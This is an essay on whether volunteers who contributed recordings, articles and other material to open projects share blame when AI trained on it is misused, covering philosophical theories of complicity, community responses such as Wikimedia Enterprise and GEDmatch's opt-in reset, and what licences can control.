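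Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people comfortably deceive themselves about their work. She asks instead whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation they work in. A LibriVox volunteer can coherently say "I make audiobooks." It is harder for them to maintain that "what people do with the recordings has nothing to do with me", because one of the project's basic rules is that people may do anything with them. Still, a volunteer can accept that rule without taking part in everything people do with the recordings.

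Kutz recognised that his principle has a limit. His chapter *Problematic Accountability* discusses pollution, where many people cause great damage between them without acting together. Drivers on their way to work aren't taking part in a joint project to make smog, so the usual basis for holding them accountable is missing. The volunteers are more like these drivers than like the bomber crews.

But requiring intention lets some people off too easily. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man he knows is about to burn down a house may want only the money. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, point out that one can contribute to a project without joining it, as when a householder gives money to a Boy Scout troop. For them the necessary mental elements of complicity are knowledge of the wrongdoing and knowledge that one's own act contributes to it. The summary of their framework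 expresses the degree of blame as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

where CB is the accomplice's blameworthiness. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on how voluntarily the accomplice acted and how much they knew. BF is the badness of the main wrong. CF is the size of the contribution, including how essential, how close to the wrong and how reversible it was. SP is how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

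Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula helps to show how far each excuse reduces blame. The shopkeeper doesn't share the arsonist's purpose, so SP is zero, but the other terms still add to his blame. A tiny contribution reduces a person's blame without removing it. If RF is zero, however, the total is zero, because everything else is multiplied by RF. A volunteer who had no idea that her recording could contribute to fraud, and no duty to find out, is therefore not to blame, however bad the fraud was.

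### Drops in a water cart

The average LibriVox reader supplied a minute share of the training data. Derek Parfit argued that a contribution can matter morally even when its effect is too small to notice. In one of his best-known examples, many wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and each of many people has a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. One pint gives each man an extra drop that he may not even notice. If imperceptible effects didn't count, nobody would have a reason to pour in a pint, and the men would go without water.

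*Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) retells the Harmless Torturers case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. By the end every victim is in agony, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. In 1984 Parfit suggested that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. By 1988 he preferred to count the effects of each act separately. On that view, a torturer who adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims causes as much suffering in total as if he had tortured one person from start to finish. The philosopher Jeff McMahan asks whether putting one person through excruciating pain is no worse than giving a thousand people an increase they can't detect.

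Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, attacks the torturers' defence without adding up pains. In the example, a machine has levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which is horrible. A lottery sets it at random to a level from 0 to 999. Every possible result is then raised by one, so that the lottery runs from 1 to 1,000. If no single step makes the victim worse off, it seems that this change can't either. But levels 1 to 999 are just as likely as before, and the victim has swapped a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort for an equal chance of the horrible level, which is plainly worse. The torturers' defence therefore fails, because either some single steps do harm or an act can be wrong even when it is certain to leave the victim no worse off.

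The volunteers resemble the torturers in one respect: thousands of small acts produced a large joint effect. "I was only one of thousands" is therefore a poor defence on its own.

However, Parfit's examples assume that each extra act has the same effect, whereas extra training data tends to add less and less. In one version of his desert case, the cart is already full, so there is no reason to add another pint, which would only make a pint overflow. A voice model trained on 100,000 hours of English speech is quite close to a full cart, and one more recorded chapter probably changes nothing that a user could detect. There may be a tiny chance that it changes some result, but Elga explicitly sets aside arguments about tiny chances.

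The torturers also do only harm, and they do it directly. LibriVox's readers made recordings that helped the people they were meant for, and years later someone else used some of the recordings to harm a stranger. That person's choice doesn't automatically clear the readers of responsibility, any more than an arsonist's choice clears a shopkeeper who sold him petrol knowing what it was for. But unlike the shopkeeper, the readers did not know how their contribution would be misused.

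### What a contributor has to know

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a disagreement about how specific her awareness of the consequences has to be. Some philosophers think she must have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have foreseen that somebody might get hurt.

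LibriVox's early readers don't seem to meet even the weaker requirement. The rap song and other examples in the project's notice might embarrass a reader, but none suggests that a stranger could lose her savings.

Ignorance isn't always an excuse, since people can be to blame for not knowing. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker called Ed who strays onto private land. If Ed ignored clear signs, he is to blame. If he looked out for signs and there were none, he isn't to blame, even though he could have checked the municipal property records before setting out. Rosen then supposes that someone has slipped a map of the boundaries into Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could now find out just by opening the bag, but he has no reason to open it. Blame depends on what a person has a duty to know, which can be much less than they could easily have discovered,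 or much more if they are an expert whom others have trusted with a high-stakes decision.

VoxForge's discussion of LibriVox recordings was public from October 2006. A LibriVox volunteer could have found it in a few minutes, but reading a novel aloud gave her no reason to look.

Rosen's view has the much more radical consequence that most wrongdoers might have an excuse. *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) defends the principle that people who act from ignorance are culpable only if they are culpable for the ignorance. They might be culpable for it because they failed to find something out earlier. But if they didn't realise at the time that this failure was wrong, it came from ignorance too, and they are culpable for it only if they are culpable for that ignorance. Culpability must therefore trace back to an act that the person knew, when doing it, to be wrong all things considered. Rosen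 later called such an act "the only possible locus of original responsibility". People may not act this way very often, and outsiders can hardly ever be sure that they have.

George Sher rejects this conclusion in *Who Knew?* (2009). In his best-known case, Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone a few minutes, but a long dispute with the school makes her forget the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She is fond of the dog and never knowingly did anything wrong, but most people think she is responsible, and Sher agrees. In a passage quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, he holds that people can be responsible for a wrong they didn't notice if they had evidence of it, their failure to see it fell below some applicable standard, and the failure came from their own attitudes,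 dispositions and traits.

A review article, *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011), raises the worry that Sher may have justified only a fairly superficial kind of responsibility. Alessandra's forgetting may be attributable to her, as a clumsy movement would be, without making it appropriate to resent her.

The dispute makes no difference for the earliest LibriVox readers. Rosen would excuse them because their ignorance was innocent, and Sher would excuse them because they lacked the evidence his condition requires. It matters more for a reader who recorded in 2024 after seeing headlines about cloned-voice scams and hearing that AI companies were training models on audiobooks, but who never connected the two. Rosen would excuse her unless she had knowingly avoided the question. Sher's verdict depends on which standard applies to her. Unlike Alessandra, who had taken charge of the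 dog, a volunteer reader hasn't taken charge of strangers' voices, so it would be harsh to expect her to work out how a speech model learns. A stricter standard suits people who handle voice data for a living.

### Regret without fault

Even volunteers who accept all this may feel uncomfortable. Bernard Williams described a related feeling, which he called agent-regret, in *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any spectator, including a passenger beside him in the cab. Other people will rightly tell him that he couldn't have helped it, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. Rosen, who borrows the idea, thinks agent-regret is quite distinct from guilt, and that those the driver injures are morally obliged to forgive him.

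A feeling is fitting if it matches the facts, as fear matches a real danger. Agent-regret involves the thought that something terrible happened through something one did. This is true for the driver, because the child would have lived if he had stayed at home. It isn't true for a LibriVox reader in the case of the mother's £5,000, because the fraud would almost certainly have happened without the reader's chapters, and a fraudster committed it. If the reader feels towards the mother as the driver feels towards the child's parents, she is exaggerating her part.

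A weaker feeling, such as slight discomfort, may still fit. Kutz says that someone who brought only the wine to a picnic can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, a reader can say "we made this archive" and be pleased when a listener is grateful for a book the reader had no part in. If she can take pride in the archive's listeners, it would be a little odd if she had no reason at all to be troubled by its misuse. Pride has the better basis, since the readers were jointly trying to make free audiobooks and fraud wasn't part of that aim. But unlike a passer-by, she helped to build something that became material for a fraudster's tool, which seems enough to justify some discomfort.

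Williams noticed that agent-regret often brings a wish to make amends, but it doesn't follow that the reader owes any. The philosopher Erin Kelly argues in *Reparative Justice* that wrongdoers may have to bear the burden of repair even if they are too morally impaired to be fully blameworthy, because otherwise it would fall on their victims or on people who had done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to separate repair from blame, but it doesn't support the case against the reader, who did nothing wrong. If the fraudster can't pay, a company that profited from the model would be a more plausible source of compensation than an unpaid volunteer.

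### The same chapter in 2006 and 2026

Two volunteers record the same chapter of a novel for LibriVox, one in 2006 and the other in 2026. The first has never heard of anyone training a model on audiobooks. The second knows that developers train voice models on the archive and that fraudsters use voice models, but she records the chapter anyway.

The 2006 reader's chapter may well have gone into several models, but on all the accounts above she isn't to blame and at most has reason to feel uneasy. The 2026 reader can't use the same excuse. This makes no difference on Kutz's principle, because she still intends only to make an audiobook. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to people who participate knowingly. Whether that includes her depends on how broadly "participate" is defined. She gives a chapter to a public archive, a stranger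 may build a dataset from the archive, another stranger may train a model on the dataset, and a criminal may use the model. It would be a stretch to say that she takes part in the fraud.

In Lepora and Goodin's terms her responsibility factor has gone up, but her contribution has probably gone down, because the cart is so much fuller than it was. With invented numbers between 0 and 1, and 1 for the badness of the fraud, the formula gives something like this:

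| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 reader | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 reader | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.000005 |
| Someone who knowingly sells the fraudster a copied voice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The formula leaves out the good that the recording does. Parfit thought that what someone ought to do depends, as far as consequences matter, on expected goodness. One multiplies each possible benefit and harm by its probability, then subtracts the harms from the benefits. For example, an act with a 50 per cent chance of saving twenty people and a 20 per cent chance of killing five has an expected value of 10 − 1, or nine lives saved.

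For the 2026 reader, the benefit is close to certain. A blind listener can download a LibriVox novel for free, without proving a disability or borrowing a special player. One chapter also matters far more to an audiobook than to a voice model, since a novel missing chapter 14 is badly damaged. Another volunteer would probably have recorded it eventually, but that would have taken time from another chapter. The recording has a minute chance of making some fraud slightly easier, but making it still seems clearly right.

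Blind listeners may need her less than they needed the 2006 reader, because synthetic voices, some of them trained on LibriVox recordings, can now read almost any book aloud. This doesn't obviously count against recording, because the same technology that helps the fraudster also reads letters and websites to blind people and gives people losing their speech to motor neurone disease a voice like their own. If her chapter affects voice models at all, it contributes to these uses too.

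Lepora and Goodin would deny that the harm has disappeared. They developed their view partly with humanitarian agencies in mind, which sometimes have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. They think an agency should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, even if refusing would be worse. The reader's contribution is far smaller, but she can be just as honest about it. If the mother asked, she could answer that she had known about the risk and thought the benefit to listeners was worth it, whereas the 2006 reader would have nothing to justify.

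The decision would be harder for someone planning to record hundreds of hours in a language with very little open speech, because her recordings would make up much of the open data. They might give the language's speakers their first free audiobooks and a decent screen reader, but also give fraudsters their first convincing way to imitate those speakers' relatives. Her recordings might still not be essential, because some models can clone voices in languages they weren't trained on, as Arata and Kurihara's did in Korean. But she couldn't dismiss her contribution as negligible, and it would be reasonable to consult some of the language's speakers before she started.

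## How contributor communities have responded

Most contributors belong to a project with a forum, administrators and sometimes a non-profit behind it, and a project can do things that one volunteer can't. Few of these projects can afford to sue anyone, so much of what they do relies on community norms, which are expectations that members uphold without legal force. Members might praise people who follow a norm, for example, or refuse to help people who don't. The game developer who cloned five LibriVox readers' voices was following a norm when he sought their blessing on the forum, because he wanted the readers to think well of him. Norms may not influence a company that gets the recordings from somebody else's dataset, since it may never learn that the forum exists.

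The responses so far fall into four groups:

- continued openness: the project keeps giving its material away on the old terms
- bargaining: the project or its members ask for something in return, such as payment, credit or a promise
- new consent rules: the project changes how it asks for permission, or who may set conditions
- withdrawal: contributors delete what they gave, or stop giving

Responses differ in whether they affect the copies that developers already hold or only future contributions, and in which problem they address. Some contributors worry about misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Others object that AI companies take a project's material without crediting it, paying for it or sending it visitors, and a remedy for these complaints may not prevent misuse.

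### LibriVox keeps the public domain

LibriVox volunteers have repeatedly asked for the option of a Creative Commons licence, mainly because companies sell the free recordings through shops such as Audible. The administrators have always refused. They argue that a licence is useless unless somebody enforces it, and they don't know who would do so or with what money. Thousands of existing recordings also include the statement that all LibriVox recordings are in the public domain, which would no longer be true if volunteers could choose a licence.

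One volunteer replied that enforcement would be up to the reader who held the copyright, and that a stern letter usually stops a seller. That is plausible when readers can find their own chapters in a shop, but much less so for a voice model, because readers can't tell by listening whether their chapters were in the training data and wouldn't know whom to write to. So the administrators' refusal probably took away less of readers' control over AI than over resale.

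Staying open does not affect existing copies, and it lets developers use future recordings on the same terms. It also keeps the books free for listeners, which is why most readers volunteered.

### Wikipedia asks for something in return

Wikipedia has changed more, because AI threatens its readership. For two decades search engines sent people to its articles, and some became editors or donors. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a study for the Swiss Wikimedia association and the think tank Open Future, reports that human traffic to all Wikipedias fell by 8 per cent in 2025, and by an average of 11.7 per cent in the first five months of 2026. Automated visitors account for 35 per cent of traffic but 65 per cent of the traffic most expensive to serve. Tarkowski and Valdelli mostly blame search engines and chatbots that answer questions on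 their own pages, and a Wikimedia manager they quote also blames social media.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, began selling a service called Wikimedia Enterprise to large reusers in 2021, before the boom in chatbots. The articles remain free, so customers pay for delivery. According to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*, paid plans include daily snapshots, a live stream of revisions and help from technical staff. The service brought in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, about 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue, and has since reported a profit. Google, the first customer, had earlier given the Foundation more than $10 million in total, in gifts that it could stop at any time.

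The Foundation can also put pressure on companies that don't pay. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation is slowing access for certain scrapers. Still, developers can get the articles without a contract. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that most major model developers are partners of the service, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Paying for Wikipedia has therefore become a norm among some of the largest companies, but others can ignore it.

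In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) call for a broader settlement among everyone involved. They argue that a few rich firms are turning volunteer labour into proprietary models worth billions. By comparison, $8.3 million is very little. It is harder to say what the firms owe, because Wikipedia's editors agreed to commercial reuse and many are proud of how widely people use their work. The editors' complaint is more convincing when it is about reciprocity rather than profit alone, because the companies depend on the encyclopaedia while drawing away the readers who keep it going.

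Tarkowski and Valdelli distinguish three approaches a project can take. It can close itself off, which protects the material but makes it less useful. It can passively accept all reuse, which they think worked while search engines were sending readers back. They recommend the third approach, an active one in which the Wikimedia movement negotiates for visible credit and for openness about how companies use the articles. Companies could also give back something other than money, such as telling editors which questions their chatbots answer badly, so that editors know which articles need work.

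The study's larger proposal is that by 2030 Wikimedia should help build and run public AI systems that lead readers back to Wikipedia. It gives Apertus, a fully open language model financed by the Swiss government, as an example of what partners could offer. Open Future's *Launch of Mosaic* (2026) describes a consortium set up for this purpose at the Wikimania conference in Paris that July. The plan would address one complaint by giving the movement more control over how its articles reach people, but it does little about the other, misuse, and could make it slightly worse. Anyone can download and modify a fully open model, and its developers can't cut off a user who turns out to be a fraudster.

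### Wikimedia's brief in the OpenAI case

On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, to accept a brief in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Foundation sides with the AI companies on training, which it considers likely to be fair use, but with the publishers on retrieval, which it considers likely not to be. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web after a user asks a question, copies passages into its prompt and builds an answer from them. On this view, a chatbot that retrieves a Wikipedia article must meet the licence's attribution and share-alike conditions.

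Stein allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists Wikimedia's brief among those supporting neither party.

The Wikimedia Foundation has reasons to oppose both a strict copyright rule and blanket fair use. Its staff have long built machine-learning tools, which editors use to catch vandalism and plagiarism. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Foundation's warning that too strict a rule could limit the supply of such tools, while blanket fair use "could lead to a more closed web", leaving editors with fewer sources to cite. Retrieval is also the AI use that most directly replaces visits to Wikipedia. That the position suits the Foundation doesn't make it wrong, but an editor's interests may differ. Editors who object to any AI training on their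 articles now have the Foundation, which hosts those articles, arguing in court that the training was probably lawful.

If the judge agreed completely, models already trained on Wikipedia would not change. Future chatbots would have to credit the articles they retrieve, and some readers would presumably follow the links. The ruling would make no difference to someone using a chatbot to write convincing scam emails.

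Wikipedia editors' norms deal mostly with what goes into the encyclopaedia. According to The A.V. Club, Wikipedia banned AI-generated content earlier in 2026. The ban addresses a harm, since a false article misleads readers and then becomes training data for the next model. The danger is greatest in small languages. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The administrators of the Greenlandic edition closed it in September 2025 because they thought AI-generated text was damaging the language. When a language has little else online, closing its encyclopaedia also removes one of the few places where its speakers could have added something better.

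### iNaturalist's members object to a grant

iNaturalist's members had to bargain with the non-profit that runs the project. On 10 June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to develop generative AI tools. The new tool was supposed to explain the species names that the app already suggested and describe how to tell similar species apart, apparently by drawing on comments that members had written to help one another.

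Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that many critics objected to the energy and water that generative AI uses, and to mining for its hardware, which destroys the habitats they record. Others expected the AI tool to invent identification tips. Some feared that an authoritative-sounding tool built with their data would devalue the work of professional taxonomists. Some members said they would delete their accounts.

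A model trained on these members' photographs had been suggesting names for years, and many members presumably liked its suggestions. A suggested name is easy to check because other members confirm or correct it. A fluent paragraph about how to distinguish two beetles is harder to check, and generating such paragraphs would replace work that experts do for one another. The members accepted the first use of their contributions and rejected the second, although the same licences might well have allowed both.

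The threat to leave was serious. About 430,000 people identify species on the site, which holds some 250 million observations, an average of roughly 580 per person. The work is surely spread very unevenly, so losing a few hundred specialists could leave whole groups of insects with no one to identify them.

iNaturalist responded within a day. It apologised for communicating badly, said it would not replace identification by people, and promised that Google would get no special access to members' data. It also undertook to drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, damaged data quality or had too large an environmental impact. Its director, Scott Loarie, promised not to release "AI generated slop" on the site. Some members remained dissatisfied because they still couldn't tell whether iNaturalist was going to use generative AI.

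After two days of angry comments, iNaturalist's members had received several promises about a tool that didn't exist yet. The promise about Google is narrower than it may sound, because Google can still download whatever iNaturalist makes public. Energy use and wrong identifications are real harms, but they come from the tool working as planned or working badly, rather than from misuse. The objections that Scientific American lists do not include poaching, the most obvious misuse of a map of rare species.

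### Mozilla offers control to new contributors

Mozilla's response focuses on how people contribute speech data. The Mozilla Data Collective, which now distributes Common Voice, also accepts other groups' datasets. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, based on a talk about the platform, sets out the Collective's recommended practices. Projects should get permission to collect, keep and distribute speech, and let contributors control who uses it, where and for what. They should also follow the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Indigenous groups developed for data about their peoples.

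On the platform, a community can choose its own licence, decide who gets the data and charge for it. A group of speakers could share recordings with a university that wants to build a screen reader and turn down a company that sells cloned voices. LibriVox readers never had these choices. But the platform gives them to "data owners", and the owner of a corpus may be a researcher who recorded other people. In that case, whether the speakers have any control depends on what the researcher promised them.

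Common Voice "continues unchanged" under CC0, with about 36,000 hours of speech in 300 languages from more than a million people. The stricter options are for communities that want something other than full openness. The Open Source Initiative concedes that individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from models. Mozilla's new rules could therefore prevent some misuse of speech not yet recorded, provided that communities ask applicants about their plans and applicants answer truthfully, but they offer very little to existing contributors.

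### GEDmatch asks everyone again

A project could go further and ask its existing contributors for permission again, as GEDmatch did. People upload their commercial DNA test results to the GEDmatch website to find relatives who used a different testing company. In 2018, police in California uploaded a DNA profile from old crime scenes, found distant cousins of the unknown killer, and used their family trees to identify Joseph DeAngelo as the Golden State Killer. He later pleaded guilty to 13 murders. GEDmatch's users had not expected to help the police, and its founders had not known about the search.

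GEDmatch told users that the police could search the site in cases of murder and sexual assault. In May 2019, after an outcry over an exception it had made for a violent assault in Utah, it closed every profile to police searches unless the user opted in. The number of profiles the police could search dropped from over a million to almost none. That November, Kashmir Hill and Heather Murphy reported that about 185,000 of the site's 1.3 million users, or 14 per cent, had opted in.

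The other 86 per cent did not necessarily object. In a 2018 survey of about 1,600 people by Christi Guerrini and colleagues, 79 per cent supported police searches of websites like GEDmatch. The respondents were not GEDmatch users, but the gap between that figure and the 14 per cent who opted in is so wide that inertia probably explains much of it. Many users must have uploaded a file years earlier, found a cousin or two and never logged in again. Their silence counted as consent under the old default and as refusal under the new one, but it doesn't show what they wanted.

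The reset made the database far less useful to the police. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that, for an American of European descent, a search of 1.28 million profiles would find a third cousin or closer relative about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose relatives join independently of one another, and let λ be the average number of such relatives in the database. The chance of finding at least one is

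P = 1 − e^(−λ)

A P of 0.6 gives a λ of about 0.92. With only 14 per cent of the profiles, λ falls to about 0.13 and P to about 0.12. This suggests that four out of five searches that succeeded would have failed with the smaller set. The estimate is rough because relatives often take these tests together.

GEDmatch could do this because it kept the profiles on its own servers and the police had to search them there. The new rule therefore covered data that people had given years before, which no other response in this section achieves. It also addressed the disputed use itself rather than money or credit. But the protection was incomplete. A Florida judge gave a detective a warrant to search the whole database, including the profiles of people who hadn't opted in. Police could instead turn to FamilyTreeDNA, a testing company that allowed searches unless customers opted out. A user who opts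 in also exposes cousins who never joined.

A speech project that copied GEDmatch would do itself more damage and protect its contributors less. Common Voice averages 120 hours per language. If 14 per cent of contributors renewed their consent and each had given the same amount, an average of 17 hours per language would remain. English would still have plenty of data, but many small languages would have too little to build a decent speech recogniser. Developers would also keep any old versions they had downloaded. Asking for consent again makes more sense for a use that the project can still control, or for new releases in which contributors could refuse voice cloning without leaving altogether.

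### Deleting answers and leaving

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. On 6 May 2024 the company that owns it announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some users tried to delete their best answers. The site doesn't let people delete an answer that the questioner has accepted, so these users replaced the text with protests. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some accounts for a week. The users had little ground for appeal because they had granted an irrevocable licence when they posted.

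The deletions would have done little to hinder AI even if they had lasted. The company had for years published copies of the whole site for anyone to download, and AI developers had already trained models on them. Programmers who still looked things up for themselves would have lost the answers. Users who stop answering questions may have more effect, because AI developers don't already have copies of answers about future software. But they can replace some of those answers with manuals and with code that a model has written and tested.

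Far more people left Stack Overflow without protesting. The site received over 200,000 questions a month at its peak. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the number fell by more than 75 per cent after AI coding tools arrived in late 2022, and by early 2025 was back to the level of the site's first year. Questions were already declining, but the tools clearly sped this up. Most of these people had found a faster way to get an answer. Together they did what the protesters wanted to do, and it hurt the site much more than it hurt the AI companies.

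In 2023, moderators acted together to close more than 8,000 of Reddit's discussion forums. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe this as a protest against Reddit's dealings with AI companies, though the moderators' main complaint was about new charges that threatened the apps they used. Reddit later licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI.

Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for about an hour each. They define a "reluctant data contributor" as someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a chance to refuse. Their clearest example is Sabrina, a volunteer moderator on a platform that supplies text for language models. She knows and dislikes how companies use her work. As she sees it, she can either leave the community or keep helping it and,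 by doing so, help the companies too.

Sabrina insists that her continued work isn't consent. Her staying is weak evidence of what she wants, even though she knows the terms and people arguably agree to most things this way. If she left, she would have to give up the people she has been helping, which has nothing to do with AI. Her decision shows only that she values them more than she minds the training. An option to exclude her posts would let her make the two choices separately, at least for posts she hasn't written yet.

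Twelve interviews can't show how common this reluctance is, especially since the researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. They do show that informing people is not enough to solve the problem, since Sabrina was better informed than most of her fellow moderators and that made her more uncomfortable.

The interview that comes closest to addressing misuse is with Katie, a paid worker rather than a volunteer. She labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, until she came across a task that involved tagging photographs of border crossings. She realized that somebody might use her labels for a purpose she disagreed with, so she stopped. She has since campaigned for data workers' rights. Her refusal worked better than deleting old answers in one respect, because nobody could copy labels she hadn't made. But another worker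 could still accept the task.

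## What licences can and cannot control

Contributors who want to share their work but rule out some uses can attach a licence with conditions. Copyright gives the author of a work exclusive rights, mainly to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence lets other people do those things on the author's terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the permission, and the author can sue for infringement.

A licence condition can restrict only acts that would infringe copyright without the licence. If a novelist printed "not to be read on trains" on the title page, passengers could ignore it, because reading a book doesn't require permission under copyright. Likewise, a condition binds an AI developer only if copyright protects the material, the developer does something with it that copyright reserves to the author, and no legal exception allows that use.

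Training usually meets the first two requirements, since developers have to copy a photograph or a program to train on it. The third is in dispute, and in the United States it depends on whether training is fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on this point in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but distinguished that tool from generative AI.

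A 2019 European Union directive lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable way. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. It is unsettled what counts as machine-readable beyond robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should avoid.

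| Licence term | If training needs the author's permission | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | There is no condition to break | There is no condition to break |
| Attribution | The developer must credit the author, perhaps among millions | Credit is due only if someone distributes a copy or adaptation |
| Non-commercial | A company can't train a product on the work | It can |
| Copyleft | The developer may have to share the model on the same terms, if the model counts as an adaptation | The condition matters only for outputs that copy the work |

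Where training needs no permission, a photographer who kept commercial rights has no more control over it than a LibriVox reader who gave up all rights. According to the counts in *Creative Commons Biometrics* (Harvey, 2022), Flickr had about 464 million pictures and videos under Creative Commons licences with conditions, and 302 million of them, or 65 per cent, were under licences that barred commercial use.

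Licences have more control over curators who redistribute works, because copying and sharing a work requires permission much more clearly than training on it does. COCO, a widely used collection for training software to detect objects, includes 57,245 Creative Commons photographs of people. More than 99 per cent of these required credit, and Harvey found that COCO's curators gave none, although they had copied and redistributed the photographs. The curators of YFCC100M published only links and descriptions, so each user had to make the copies.

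### Doe v. GitHub

Most open-source licences let anyone reuse a program as long as the author's name and copyright notice stay with it. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, which had trained the coding tools Copilot and Codex on such programs. They sued mainly under Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law that forbids people to intentionally remove or alter "copyright management information", which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms. They did not sue for copyright infringement.

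The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026) first accepted that the programmers had standing, the right to bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint included cases in which Copilot had produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code.

The plaintiffs lost on the meaning of "remove". Removing a notice requires a copy that has one. Copilot generates new text that never carried a notice, so leaving the notice out isn't removal. Someone who recites a poem in public without naming the poet may infringe copyright but, in the court's words, "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

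The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had stripped notices from the code while preparing it for training. This argument fits the word "remove" much better, but the court held that the programmers had forfeited it because their complaint didn't properly make it. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the "complaint is not about training."

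This makes it hard to justify the headline of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), that the ruling "saves AI Training". CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting the companies, is more careful further down, where it acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability and that a close resemblance can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that does not sell a coding model, also welcomed the ruling. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) explains in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the programmers had tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

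The court did not decide whether training on open-source code is fair use, whether near-copies that Copilot produces infringe copyright, or whether stripping notices from training data breaks Section 1202. Two claims for breach of contract remain before the district court. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the district court has yet to settle whether the companies honoured the developers' licences. A contract can bind people where copyright doesn't, but only if they agreed to it, and some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

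Even if the programmers had won completely, they would have gained only credit and perhaps money. Copilot would have printed their names beside copied code, but it would still have given an attacker the same help breaking into a hospital's computers.

### Copyleft for models

Some programmers want a model trained on copyleft code to be copyleft too. The maintainer of Remind, a calendar program, has tried a cautious form of this. New wording for the program states that it isn't settled whether a model trained on the code is a derivative work, but that if it is, and fair use doesn't apply, anyone who distributes the model must do so under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. The open-source lawyer Richard Fontana, writing as rfontana (2026) in *Is it free software?*, thought this acceptable. He noted that the earlier wording had been about the model's output, which is a separate matter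 because either the model or its output could be a derivative work without the other being one.

Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains infringing copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's model infringed copyright by memorising and reproducing song lyrics. The same month the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it doesn't store them. A programmer whose code a model repeats word for word has a better case than one whose code only slightly changed the model's weights.

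Winning on both points might still achieve little. The General Public License requires people to share their source code when they distribute a program, but a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't distribute it. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reports a talk in which Fontana described how this loophole lets online services escape copyleft. The Affero version of the licence is meant to close it by extending the duty to share to programs offered as a network service. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says the Affero licence is widely regarded as "partially successful at best".

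Copyleft licences can also conflict with one another. Some code is available only under version 2 of the GNU General Public License and some only under version 3, and programmers may not combine the two in one distributed program. If a model were a derivative work of both, nobody could lawfully distribute it. A programmer who opposes AI might welcome that, but the licences would then prevent sharing.

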